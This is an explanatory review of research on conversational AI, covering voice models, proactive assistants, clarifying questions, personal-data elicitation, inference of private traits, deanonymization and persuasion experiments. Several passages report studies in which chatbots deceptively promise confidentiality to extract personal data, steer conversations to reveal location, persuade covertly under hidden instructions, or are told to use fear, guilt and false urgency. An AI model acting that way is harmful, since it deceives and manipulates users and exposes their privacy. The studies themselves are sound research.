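Such a model has to respond quickly, which leaves little time for reasoning. If a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a second model, initially GPT-5.5, and keeps talking until the answer is ready. The two models share the conversation's context. OpenAI plans to connect GPT-Live to newer reasoning models as it releases them, so the voice model and the reasoning model can improve separately.

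| OpenAI's own tests | Previous voice mode | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 45.3% | 84.2% |
| Finding obscure facts on the web | 0.7% | 75.2% |

These large gains come mostly from the model in the background, so they are a poor measure of the value of listening while speaking. A better measure is OpenAI's comparison of conversations lasting five to ten minutes, in which people preferred GPT-Live-1 to the old voice mode 75.7% of the time. They also rated interruptions and the flow of the conversation. This test also compared the product with OpenAI's own predecessor, not with a rival.

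In 2024, the French laboratory Kyutai released Moshi, a model that could listen and speak at once. OpenAI later brought the technique to a much larger audience. By OpenAI's count, more than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week.

People may also disclose information in the talk that fills a delay. In Mahmood and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT on Alexa, people often gave full answers to small talk that was only meant to cover a delay. OpenAI hasn't reported what GPT-Live's users disclose while they wait for GPT-5.5. Listening sounds could also encourage people to keep talking, as ELIZA's "Please go on" did, and a voice model can now make these sounds without interrupting.

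### Assistants that start the conversation

GPT-Live can interrupt during a conversation, but the user still has to start it. Amazon's Alexa+ can speak first in some cases, such as to suggest leaving early for work when traffic is heavy or to mention that a gift the customer wanted to buy is on sale. Apple is more cautious on its watch, which can display a suggestion to continue a recent conversation with Siri. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Pulse, which prepared daily updates for some users based partly on their past chats.

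An assistant that speaks first depends more on memory than one that waits for a question. To warn a customer about traffic on the way to work, Alexa+ must already have stored where they work and when they usually leave. If that information is out of date, it will warn them about a commute they no longer make. It also has to determine whether this is a good moment to speak, which is difficult for a speaker in a shared kitchen, where it might announce a discount on a gift to the person the gift is for.

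Of the two Alexa+ examples, the traffic warning helps the customer and earns Amazon nothing directly, while the sale reminder may help both. The customer cannot easily tell how Amazon weighed its own benefit against the customer's when it decided that the sale was worth an interruption.

OpenAI is reportedly preparing a device that would combine persistent memory with continuous listening. According to Bloomberg, as summarized in The Batch, the company plans to unveil a portable speaker without a screen by the end of 2026 and begin deliveries in early 2027. People would use it entirely through GPT-Live, and it would learn more about its owner over time.

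## Agents that ask questions: clarification and the drawing out of personal data

An assistant can learn about its user by storing what they happen to mention, as ChatGPT's memory does, or by asking questions. The answer to "How old are your children?" may help an agent choose a museum for a rainy afternoon, or it may add to a toy company's records. The user can't tell from the question who will benefit from the answer.

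*YIELD* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) classifies agents by whose goals they serve. Most conversational agents help users with tasks the users chose. An information elicitation agent questions people on behalf of an institution and succeeds if it gets the information, whether or not the person benefits.

Such questioning is often legitimate. People who agree to an oral history interview expect the interviewer to choose the questions. A doctor taking a medical history asks about things the patient didn't think to mention, and the answers serve both the clinic's records and the patient's health. Questioning becomes a problem when people don't know that they are being interviewed, or on whose behalf.

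### Learning from human interviewers

De Lima and Yang collected 2,281 transcripts of people questioning other people, totaling about 26 million tokens. The transcripts include 1,383 oral histories, many from NASA's Johnson Space Center, and 621 judicial proceedings. The rest are academic and journalistic interviews. The average transcript has 171 turns, compared with 13 to 20 in widely used collections of dialogues about tasks such as booking a restaurant.

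The researchers trained three small language models to write an interviewer's next question from the five turns before it. One version of each model simply imitated the human interviewers. Another gave more weight to questions that had led to new information, using the reward

$$\text{reward} = |E_{\text{answer}} \setminus E_{\text{earlier}}|$$

Here $E_{\text{answer}}$ is the set of names, places, events and similar items in the answer, and $E_{\text{earlier}}$ is the set that either speaker had already mentioned. The reward is the number of items in the first set that are not in the second. If an astronaut answers a question by naming two colleagues and a town for the first time, the question earns three points. The training also gave a question some credit for new items that came up later in the interview.

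De Lima and Yang used three kinds of measure. Conformity is how closely a model matches human interviewers. They measured it partly by question length and partly by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step when it predicts the human's real question. Progression is how far each turn moves away in meaning from those before it. The turn-length ratio divides the average length of the answers by that of the questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on oral histories:

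| Source of the question | Perplexity | Tokens per question | Progression | Turn-length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | – | 18.9 | 0.755 | 3.19 |
| Model with written instructions only | 30.4 | 42.9 | 0.653 | 2.22 |
| Model trained by imitation | 11.0 | 11.6 | 0.743 | 3.67 |
| Model trained with the reward | 11.6 | 12.6 | 0.734 | 3.60 |

With instructions alone, the model asked long questions and stayed close to subjects already covered. After training, it asked much shorter questions and moved the conversation on at about the rate humans do. A higher progression score is not always better, since randomly shuffling the interview turns raised it to 0.821.

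No live person answered any of these questions. The turn-length ratio uses answers from the original transcripts, so a model could raise its ratio by asking shorter questions, even if those questions would not have drawn out more. When paid raters compared questions for 100 excerpts, they preferred the untrained model's, giving it 4.17 out of 5 for probing effectively, against 3.71 for the human interviewers and about 3.5 for the trained models. De Lima and Yang think the raters were rewarding longer, more polished questions. That may be right, but only interviews with real people can show which questions draw out more.

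### Why models guess instead of asking

Most users need an agent that notices when their request leaves something out, not one that interviews them. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information.

Researchers tested whether models ask for missing information by removing parts of complete requests. For example, they started with "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". They first removed only the goal, changing "summarize" to "work on" but keeping the five points and the economic focus. A vaguer version was just "Help me work on this article". Another language model played a user who knew the full request and revealed a missing fact only when asked about it.

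All seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested usually answered without asking for clarification. On the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 asked 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 3.6%. Larger models were not consistently better. The harm from a wrong guess depends on the subject. Zhang and colleagues cite a medical study in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 94.9% to 34.5%, a drop they attribute to incomplete descriptions of symptoms. A model that took a proper history might recover some of that accuracy.

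Models often answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification, even when they can identify the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so only about 5% of the time. The models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

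These were older models (the newest was GPT-4.1), and most also called many clear questions ambiguous. Some of their apparent insight may therefore be a tendency to answer "ambiguous" when anyone raises the possibility. But Zhang and colleagues found something similar in a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. With a written instruction encouraging it to ask questions, it did so on 47% of the vaguest requests, up from 2%, so it was already able to ask but usually didn't.

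Models likely guess instead of asking because they are trained on human preferences for single replies. Suppose someone says, "Book me a table at Luigi's on Friday," without giving the size of the party. A rater compares "Done, a table for two at seven" with "How many of you are there?" The question looks like a delay next to a finished booking, and the rater never sees the user's next message, which says there are four people. If many raters choose the finished reply, the model learns to guess.

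*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people also seldom ask about ambiguous wording, and often act first and then check that they did the right thing. Asking rarely is therefore not a fault in itself, but an agent needs to ask when a wrong guess would cause more trouble than asking.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to take that cost into account. Their method scores a reply by how the conversation is likely to end:

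$$\text{value of reply } m = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,[\,R(h, m, f)\,]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a possible continuation, and $R$ is a score for the whole conversation. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_f$ means the average over many continuations, which the researchers generated by having another language model play the user. The score $R$ rises if the user gets what they wanted and if a judge model rates the exchange as engaging, and falls as the conversation gets longer.

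The booking at Luigi's can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a correct booking scores 1 point and each extra exchange subtracts 0.1. A guess of two people is right 40% of the time. When it is wrong, the user has to correct it, and the agent then gets the booking right only 70% of the time because, as Laban and colleagues found, models tend to stick to their earlier answers. Guessing therefore scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.76 on average. If asking leads to the right booking 95% of the time after one extra exchange, it scores 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the agent should ask. But if this user books for two people 80% of the time, guessing scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, so the agent should guess.

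Wu and colleagues give a similar example from programming. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for, while another asks how the user wants the text handled. A judge rating each reply by itself for helpfulness preferred the code, but scoring how the conversation would likely continue after each reply favoured the question.

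The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, did better than the original model did when instructed to ask questions. For example, its accuracy on hard maths problems was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", though others had to repeat information they had already given.

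It also asked too many questions. In a separate test, it sought clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 96% for GPT-4o, and asked needless questions about the rest. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) guards against this by favouring the direct answer in training when asking and answering lead to equally good results.

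Zhang and colleagues reduced needless questions much further. For each training request, they mapped out many possible questions in advance, along with the simulated user's replies and possible follow-up questions. They scored each question by the missing facts it recovered immediately and by the quality of the final answers it could lead to.

| Share of requests on which Qwen3.5-27B asked | Goal unclear | Goal and details missing | Nothing missing |
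|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask for clarification equally often on almost all requests, while training taught it to tell incomplete requests from complete ones. Training helped less on unfamiliar material. On ambiguous factual questions from another collection, the trained model asked for clarification only 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%.

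The simulated user was also unusually helpful, as in Laban and colleagues' experiment. A poor simulated user can even make an agent do worse for asking good questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) reports a check of eight conversations. A small model playing the user gave an answer that fitted its supposed intention in only one of them, while a somewhat larger model did so in all eight.

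Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how far such training carries over to real people. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 participants compare the results. After training with a model that was merely told to play a user, the assistant won 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance. After training with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, it won 58%. Wu and colleagues also used a model that was merely told to play a user, and their assistant still helped real writers, so such training can work. But Zhang and colleagues' figures of around 90% have not been comparably tested with people.

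Their method also shows how little separates a clarifying question from elicitation. Leaving out scaling factors, the immediate reward for a question is

$$\text{reward} = |(E_{\text{answer}} \cap U) \setminus E_{\text{earlier}}|$$

where $U$ is the list of facts that the user's request requires, and the symbol $\cap$ keeps only the facts that are on that list. Without $U$, this is essentially De Lima and Yang's reward for interviewers. As with the slots of a frame-based system, whoever writes the list could add the user's income. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They recommend that companies restrict what a model may ask for, check its questions on sensitive subjects and let users decline to answer.

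### Twelve chatbots and 502 people

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that system prompts alone, without training the model, can make it collect personal data. The experiment directly tests Rosenberg's claim that agents can draw out such data. It also recorded what real users said in reply, which Bispham and colleagues had not done when they counted the sensitive questions that Alexa skills asked.

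The study's 12 chatbots each combined one of four sets of instructions with one of three open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B or Llama 3 70B. The benign chatbots had ordinary instructions to converse. The direct ones asked for personal information at every opportunity. The useful-first ones dealt with the user's request before asking. The reciprocal ones also dealt with the request, but added sympathy, short accounts of other people's experiences and assurances that the conversation was confidential. These assurances were deceptive, because the chatbots were built to collect data.

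Six hundred people recruited through the research platform Prolific completed the study. The researchers removed those who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave the same answer throughout the questionnaire, which left 502. Each person talked to one randomly chosen chatbot about any subject they liked, with some suggestions to start from. They knew the study was about their experience with a chatbot but not that it was about disclosure. Afterwards, the researchers explained its real purpose and allowed anyone to withdraw their data.

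Software searched the conversations for 103 categories of personal information, and its results agreed well with a researcher's manual check of 60 conversations. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Some also disclosed their income or health conditions.

| Strategy | Personal data collected | How participants saw it | Confirmed cases of false data |
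|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | Low risk | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with useful-first | Intrusive and risky | 16 |
| Useful first | Most, level with direct | Intrusive and risky | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Less than those two, but far more than benign | Close to benign | 4 |

The last column comes from a check on a sample of participants. Some had said in the questionnaire that they gave false information, and the researchers compared what these participants had told the chatbot with their Prolific records. Of the 41 whose claims could be checked, 40 had given false data.

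The direct and useful-first chatbots collected significantly more items than the reciprocal ones, although the paper's abstract calls the reciprocal strategy the most effective. It was best only in a broader sense, because people trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones, considered their questions about as relevant, and were no more likely to report lying to them. Zhan and colleagues didn't count the true items each strategy obtained, so the direct chatbots may still have collected more true items in total, mixed with more false ones.

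The conversations help explain the difference. All three kinds of malicious chatbot asked for personal data about equally often, but the direct and useful-first ones tended to change the subject to ask. When one participant who wanted advice on changing jobs described a problem with colleagues, the useful-first chatbot asked for the participant's name and age. Another participant said of a direct chatbot, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Participants expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbots, a fifth of those with the useful-first ones, and none of those with the reciprocal ones. However, a few people found the reciprocal chatbots' stories about others' experiences fake.

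The useful-first strategy had a sound rationale, since people often trade privacy for something of value. It may have failed to beat the direct strategy because the two were so similar in practice. In more than half of their conversations, the direct chatbots also dealt with the user's request before asking for data, without being told to.

The reciprocal chatbots asked about whatever the person was already discussing. When one participant wanted advice about a honeymoon, the chatbot asked how the couple had met. The participant replied that they had been friends since the age of 16 and that their mother still opposed the marriage. This story reveals far more about the person than an age and a postcode would, but a count of data items gives it little more weight.

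The amount of data collected also depended on the model. Llama 3 70B collected the most, partly because it asked several questions at once, which some people found overwhelming. Mistral 7B collected the least because it often stopped asking questions after the first few turns and just answered the user.

### The comparison with a form

Zhan and colleagues also compared the chatbots with an ordinary form, which they later gave to another 50 people. These people could enter personal details in return for a more personal chat, but only 12 (24%) entered anything. With the chatbots, 39 of 40 people disclosed personal data to the useful-first version of Llama 3 70B, and 40 of 43 to the reciprocal version.

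This is a large difference, but the form was an unusually weak comparison. It had a button for continuing without giving any data, and it asked for everything before the person had received any help. The researchers compared it with the two most successful chatbots, and the 50 people were not part of the original random assignment. In a conversation, a hobby mentioned in passing also counts as a disclosure, whereas someone filling in a form has to decide to disclose it.

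Another of their comparisons is less fair because it compares the share of questions answered with the share of people who filled in every field of the form. They report that people answered 84% and 88% of the two chatbots' personal questions, while only 6% of those offered the form completed it. All three people who completed the form gave false information.

The participants were experienced online workers, paid $4 for about 20 minutes, and some may have answered questions because they thought that was the job. They may also have trusted a university's website more than a stranger's. Zhan and colleagues reply that many participants lied to the chatbots even about facts Prolific already held, which suggests they were protecting themselves much as they would elsewhere. Still, nobody stood to lose money or a job by answering honestly. Each person had only one conversation, and the models were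 small or old by the standards of 2026. Stronger models might be more tactful interviewers, but this experiment can't show by how much.

Zhan and colleagues show that an agent can draw out personal data without knowing anything about the user beforehand. All the chatbots started with no stored facts, yet the malicious ones collected far more personal data than the benign ones. The conversation so far probably helped the reciprocal chatbots choose questions that seemed natural, but the researchers didn't test this separately, because every chatbot could use that context.

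### What a model can infer without asking

People can reveal where they live even when they refuse to say. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

Staab and colleagues tested how well nine models could infer eight traits, including location, age, income and relationship status, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess matched the researchers' labels about 85% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95% of the time. The researchers had also inferred these labels from the comments, so the labels could have been wrong. Labelling took them about 112 hours, and they estimate that a model did such work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of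 the cost. Software that removes personal details from text didn't solve the problem, since models could still use regional slang and other clues.

They also simulated a chatbot with a public task, such as helping with travel, and a hidden task of learning about the user. It steered the conversation towards subjects where seemingly harmless answers would reveal personal information. Such a chatbot could ask about someone's commute and learn which city they live in. Users wary of personal questions, as many were with Zhan and colleagues' direct chatbots, would have less reason to lie to it.

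Ordinary requests can reveal just as much. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who asks ChatGPT for help with an email requesting sick leave. The email may let a model infer her position at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health. The researchers distinguish such inferences from memory. Deleting a saved fact doesn't stop a model from inferring it again from other conversations.

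Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that shows people what a model could infer about them from their ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users judged 215 of these inferences. They were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to have it. They were much less willing to let advertisers and outside apps use the inferences than to let the chatbot's provider use them. Because the participants were willing to share their chat histories with researchers, they may be less worried about privacy than the general public.

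Enough inferred traits can identify a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 accounts that users of the technology forum Hacker News had publicly linked to their real names, and removed the identifying details. An AI agent with web search correctly named 226 of the users, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so truly anonymous accounts should be harder to identify. But each attempt cost only a few dollars, while a human investigator might need hours.

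The same method worked on interviews conducted by an AI. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted transcripts in which scientists discussed how they used AI in their work. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of them and judged that it had correctly identified nine of the scientists. The interviews were legitimate, and the published text did not include the scientists' names. Zhan and colleagues had their participants' consent to publish the chatbot conversations anonymously, but decided against it when they found that a career history could identify a participant even if it contained no names.

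## Experiments on persuasion by conversation, 2024 to 2026

An agent that knows someone's age, job and politics, whether by asking or by inference, may still be unable to use this information to change the person's mind. Rosenberg assumed in 2023 that it could. Since then, experiments on persuasion by language models have recruited more than 100,000 people. An agent might persuade by using what it knows about the user, by adjusting to the user's replies, or just by supplying arguments and facts. Few experiments separate all three, but several isolate one.

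### A ten-minute debate with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people in the United States took part in short online debates. Each person first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The software then paired them with another participant or with GPT-4 and, in half the debates, showed the opponent this information. It also chose a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, and randomly assigned the person a side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

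The researchers compared each kind of opponent with a human who knew nothing about the participant:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| A person with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first result is clearly different from zero. It is also easy to misread, because odds are not percentages of people. For any rating $a$ on the scale,

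$$\text{odds} = \frac{P(\text{agreement with opponent} > a)}{P(\text{agreement with opponent} \le a)}$$

If, hypothetically, 30% of those who debate an uninformed human finish with a rating of 4 or 5 for the opponent's side, the odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Raising the odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44% of people, an increase of 14 percentage points. Some of the 44% would have agreed with the opponent from the start, because the software assigned sides at random.

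The study's other well-known figure, 64.4%, comes from the same result: 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. If people who debated the informed GPT-4 were paired with people who debated an uninformed human, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of pairs, excluding ties, in which both opponents were equally persuasive. If half of all pairs were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in only 32% of the total. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) nonetheless call this figure a "64.4% success rate" in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*.

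Debates with every opponent except the informed GPT-4 tended to harden people's opinions, moving them towards the side they had been arguing for. Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore be that it avoided this hardening. Its advantage was not statistically significant on topics where people held strong opinions.

Both versions of GPT-4 could reply to the participant and make arguments, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the six facts. The facts raised the odds by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49), an increase that was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04). GPT-4's writing style barely changed when it had the facts, so Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts changed which issues it raised.

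### 76,977 people and 707 issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested many more features of an agent in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The model was instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. People could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

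The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average ratings between people who had a persuasive conversation and a control group that did not. The typical condition produced a shift of 9.4 points. Because this is an average, most people may have moved a little, or a few may have moved a lot.

| Change to the agent | Points gained | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 6.1 |
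| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 6.9 |
| Training for persuasion with a reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Training for persuasion with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 | 8.5 |

In the first two rows, conversation is more persuasive than a fixed message by the same model. Adjusting to replies may or may not be the reason, because a nine-minute conversation also has room for more arguments than a 200-word message. The number of checkable claims probably can't explain the whole gap. Conversations contained an average of 5.6 such claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. If GPT-4o's conversations were typical, this would predict a gap of only about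 1.7 points even if the message contained no claims. The rest could come from adjusting to replies or from spending longer on the subject.

About 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of a single conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

Training models for persuasion made them as much as 51% more persuasive. The successful method used a reward model to predict how far each possible reply would move the user's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

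Of these methods, the reward model is the closest to Rosenberg's loop, because it scored the next reply based on the conversation so far. But it may have just selected better arguments that would have worked on anyone. The experiments did not compare it with a version that ignored the user's replies.

Prompting changed the model's persuasiveness by up to 27%. The most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two prompts did worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which had the model appeal to the user's core values, and deep canvassing, a political campaigning method in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens to them. In these experiments, at least, an agent that began with questions was less persuasive than one that argued its case from the start.

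The number of claims explained 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. This is strong evidence that information matters, though a prompt that adds facts may also change a model's tone and the length of its replies.

### More facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but rated claims from the most persuasive methods as less accurate.

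When prompted to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The same prompt to use facts lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model also lowered accuracy, by 2.2 percentage points among the open models.

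Making false claims does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, models make false claims when they have to produce many facts quickly and run short of true ones that support their case.

The researchers also estimated that an agent combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personalization would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at first. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

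### Why the two studies seem to disagree about personalization

In the debates, giving GPT-4 six facts about a person raised its odds of persuading them by about 49%. Models in the British experiments could have much richer information, including the user's initial rating and their reasons for it in their own words. Some also had details such as age, education and party. Personalization in these experiments added only 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

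Some of the disagreement is only apparent. The 81.2% figure compares an informed GPT-4 with an uninformed human, so it combines the effect of the information with any advantage GPT-4 had without it. But a 49% rise in the odds is still large, enough to raise agreement in a group from 50% to 60%.

Chance could account for much of the rest. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates with each version of GPT-4, so the true effect of the facts could be much smaller than their estimate. The British experiments were large enough to put the average gain between 0.22 and 0.64 points with 95% confidence.

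Personal facts may also have been more useful in the debates. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of argument mattered, while a model with seven turns can try several. The software also assigned the debaters their sides, so their messages revealed little about their own views. In the British experiments, people expressed their own views, and even a model with no stored personal facts could learn their objections from the conversation. Neither study tested these explanations.

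Studies also measure persuasion in different ways, which adds to the confusion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found seven suitable studies, whose measures included changes in attitude, intentions to act, compliance and how effective people thought a message was. People could rate a message as effective because it feels written for them, even if it doesn't change their opinions.

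A later experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues shows that using personal facts about readers does not always make a text persuasive. The 835 participants read texts on ten issues, chosen from those on which opinions had moved most in the GPT-4 debates. Every model tailored its texts to the reader's profile, but GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. Participants could not reply, and the experiment included no untailored GPT-4 texts for comparison, so it could not isolate the effect of tailoring.

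The same experiment tested training in three stages. The researchers first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. Further training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). A third stage, training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, added almost nothing. This is nearly the reverse of the British result, where imitating persuasive examples did not help. The starting models were very different, and good examples may have helped more with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites.

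*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that knowing a person's values could help an agent persuade them. Three chatbots used the same accurate facts about US defence spending, but one was neutral, one framed the facts to favour a smaller budget, and one framed them to favour a larger budget. Among 336 participants, the framing alone moved people's choices. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, often by taking a firmer position than before. An agent that knew the user's politics might avoid the wrong frame. The study needs repeating because it was small, covered only one issue, and lost 178 of its 514 recruits, who did not finish or did not qualify.

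### From opinions to signatures

Most of these experiments measured stated beliefs, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured behavior. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the researchers used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to try to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to another website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organization behind the petition.

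After conversations averaging seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely than a control group to sign a petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the second, they were also 6.1 points more likely to give their charity earnings to the organization behind the petition.

A prompt to provide information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes, but of the eight strategies in the second experiment it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. The strategy that increased signing the most, by 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the techniques, which included emotional appeals and helping people plan when and how to act. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

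The strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The two effects showed no correlation, but one experiment compared only 15 conditions and the other eight, too few to rule out a moderate link. Signing a petition also takes little effort, so the results may not apply to harder decisions, such as whether to be vaccinated.

### Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation

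Akbulut and colleagues tested whether a model would use less benign methods of persuasion than supplying facts and reasons, and whether these methods would work. Their nine experiments, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covered public policy, investment and health. In one, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In another, they chose between two invented food supplements.

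The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting the person to favour the risky fund. In one version they also instructed it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they instructed it not to deceive or invent information. A third group had no chatbot and instead turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers then used another model to check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

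Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. However, in the policy experiments, it did not change minds more often with those instructions than with the goal alone. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, and attacks on other groups with more, but the tactics may not have caused the difference. Gemini may, for example, have turned to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

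The cards did not adapt to what people thought, so they also allow a comparison between conversation and fixed arguments. Gemini had a clear advantage over the cards in finance and a smaller one in public policy. In health, however, the version of Gemini without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference. Participants found Gemini repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training kept it close to its instructions. The health cards were also written like customer reviews, which people may have found more convincing.

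Results also varied by country, and India differed from the other two in most comparisons. All conversations were in text. The supplements, funds and charities were fictional, so nobody suffered a real loss.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same abilities can correct false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published an experiment in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Wise and colleagues note that belief also fell among committed believers.

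Later experiments support the result. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which such dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. It also cites a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues in which the dialogues worked even when people thought they were talking to a human, so deference to a machine is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

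These conversations combined facts with close attention to each person's reasons. The model didn't need a stored profile because people told it what they believed and why. This kind of personalization depends more on following the conversation than on knowing who the user is, which suggests why background facts about users may add little. For example, someone's stated reason for doubting the moon landing is more useful for choosing a reply than their age.

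### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with an unfamiliar chatbot. Velez and colleagues came closer to everyday use by building an assistant with web search and voice and recruiting registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another AI could import a document describing their preferences. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

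For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

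| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
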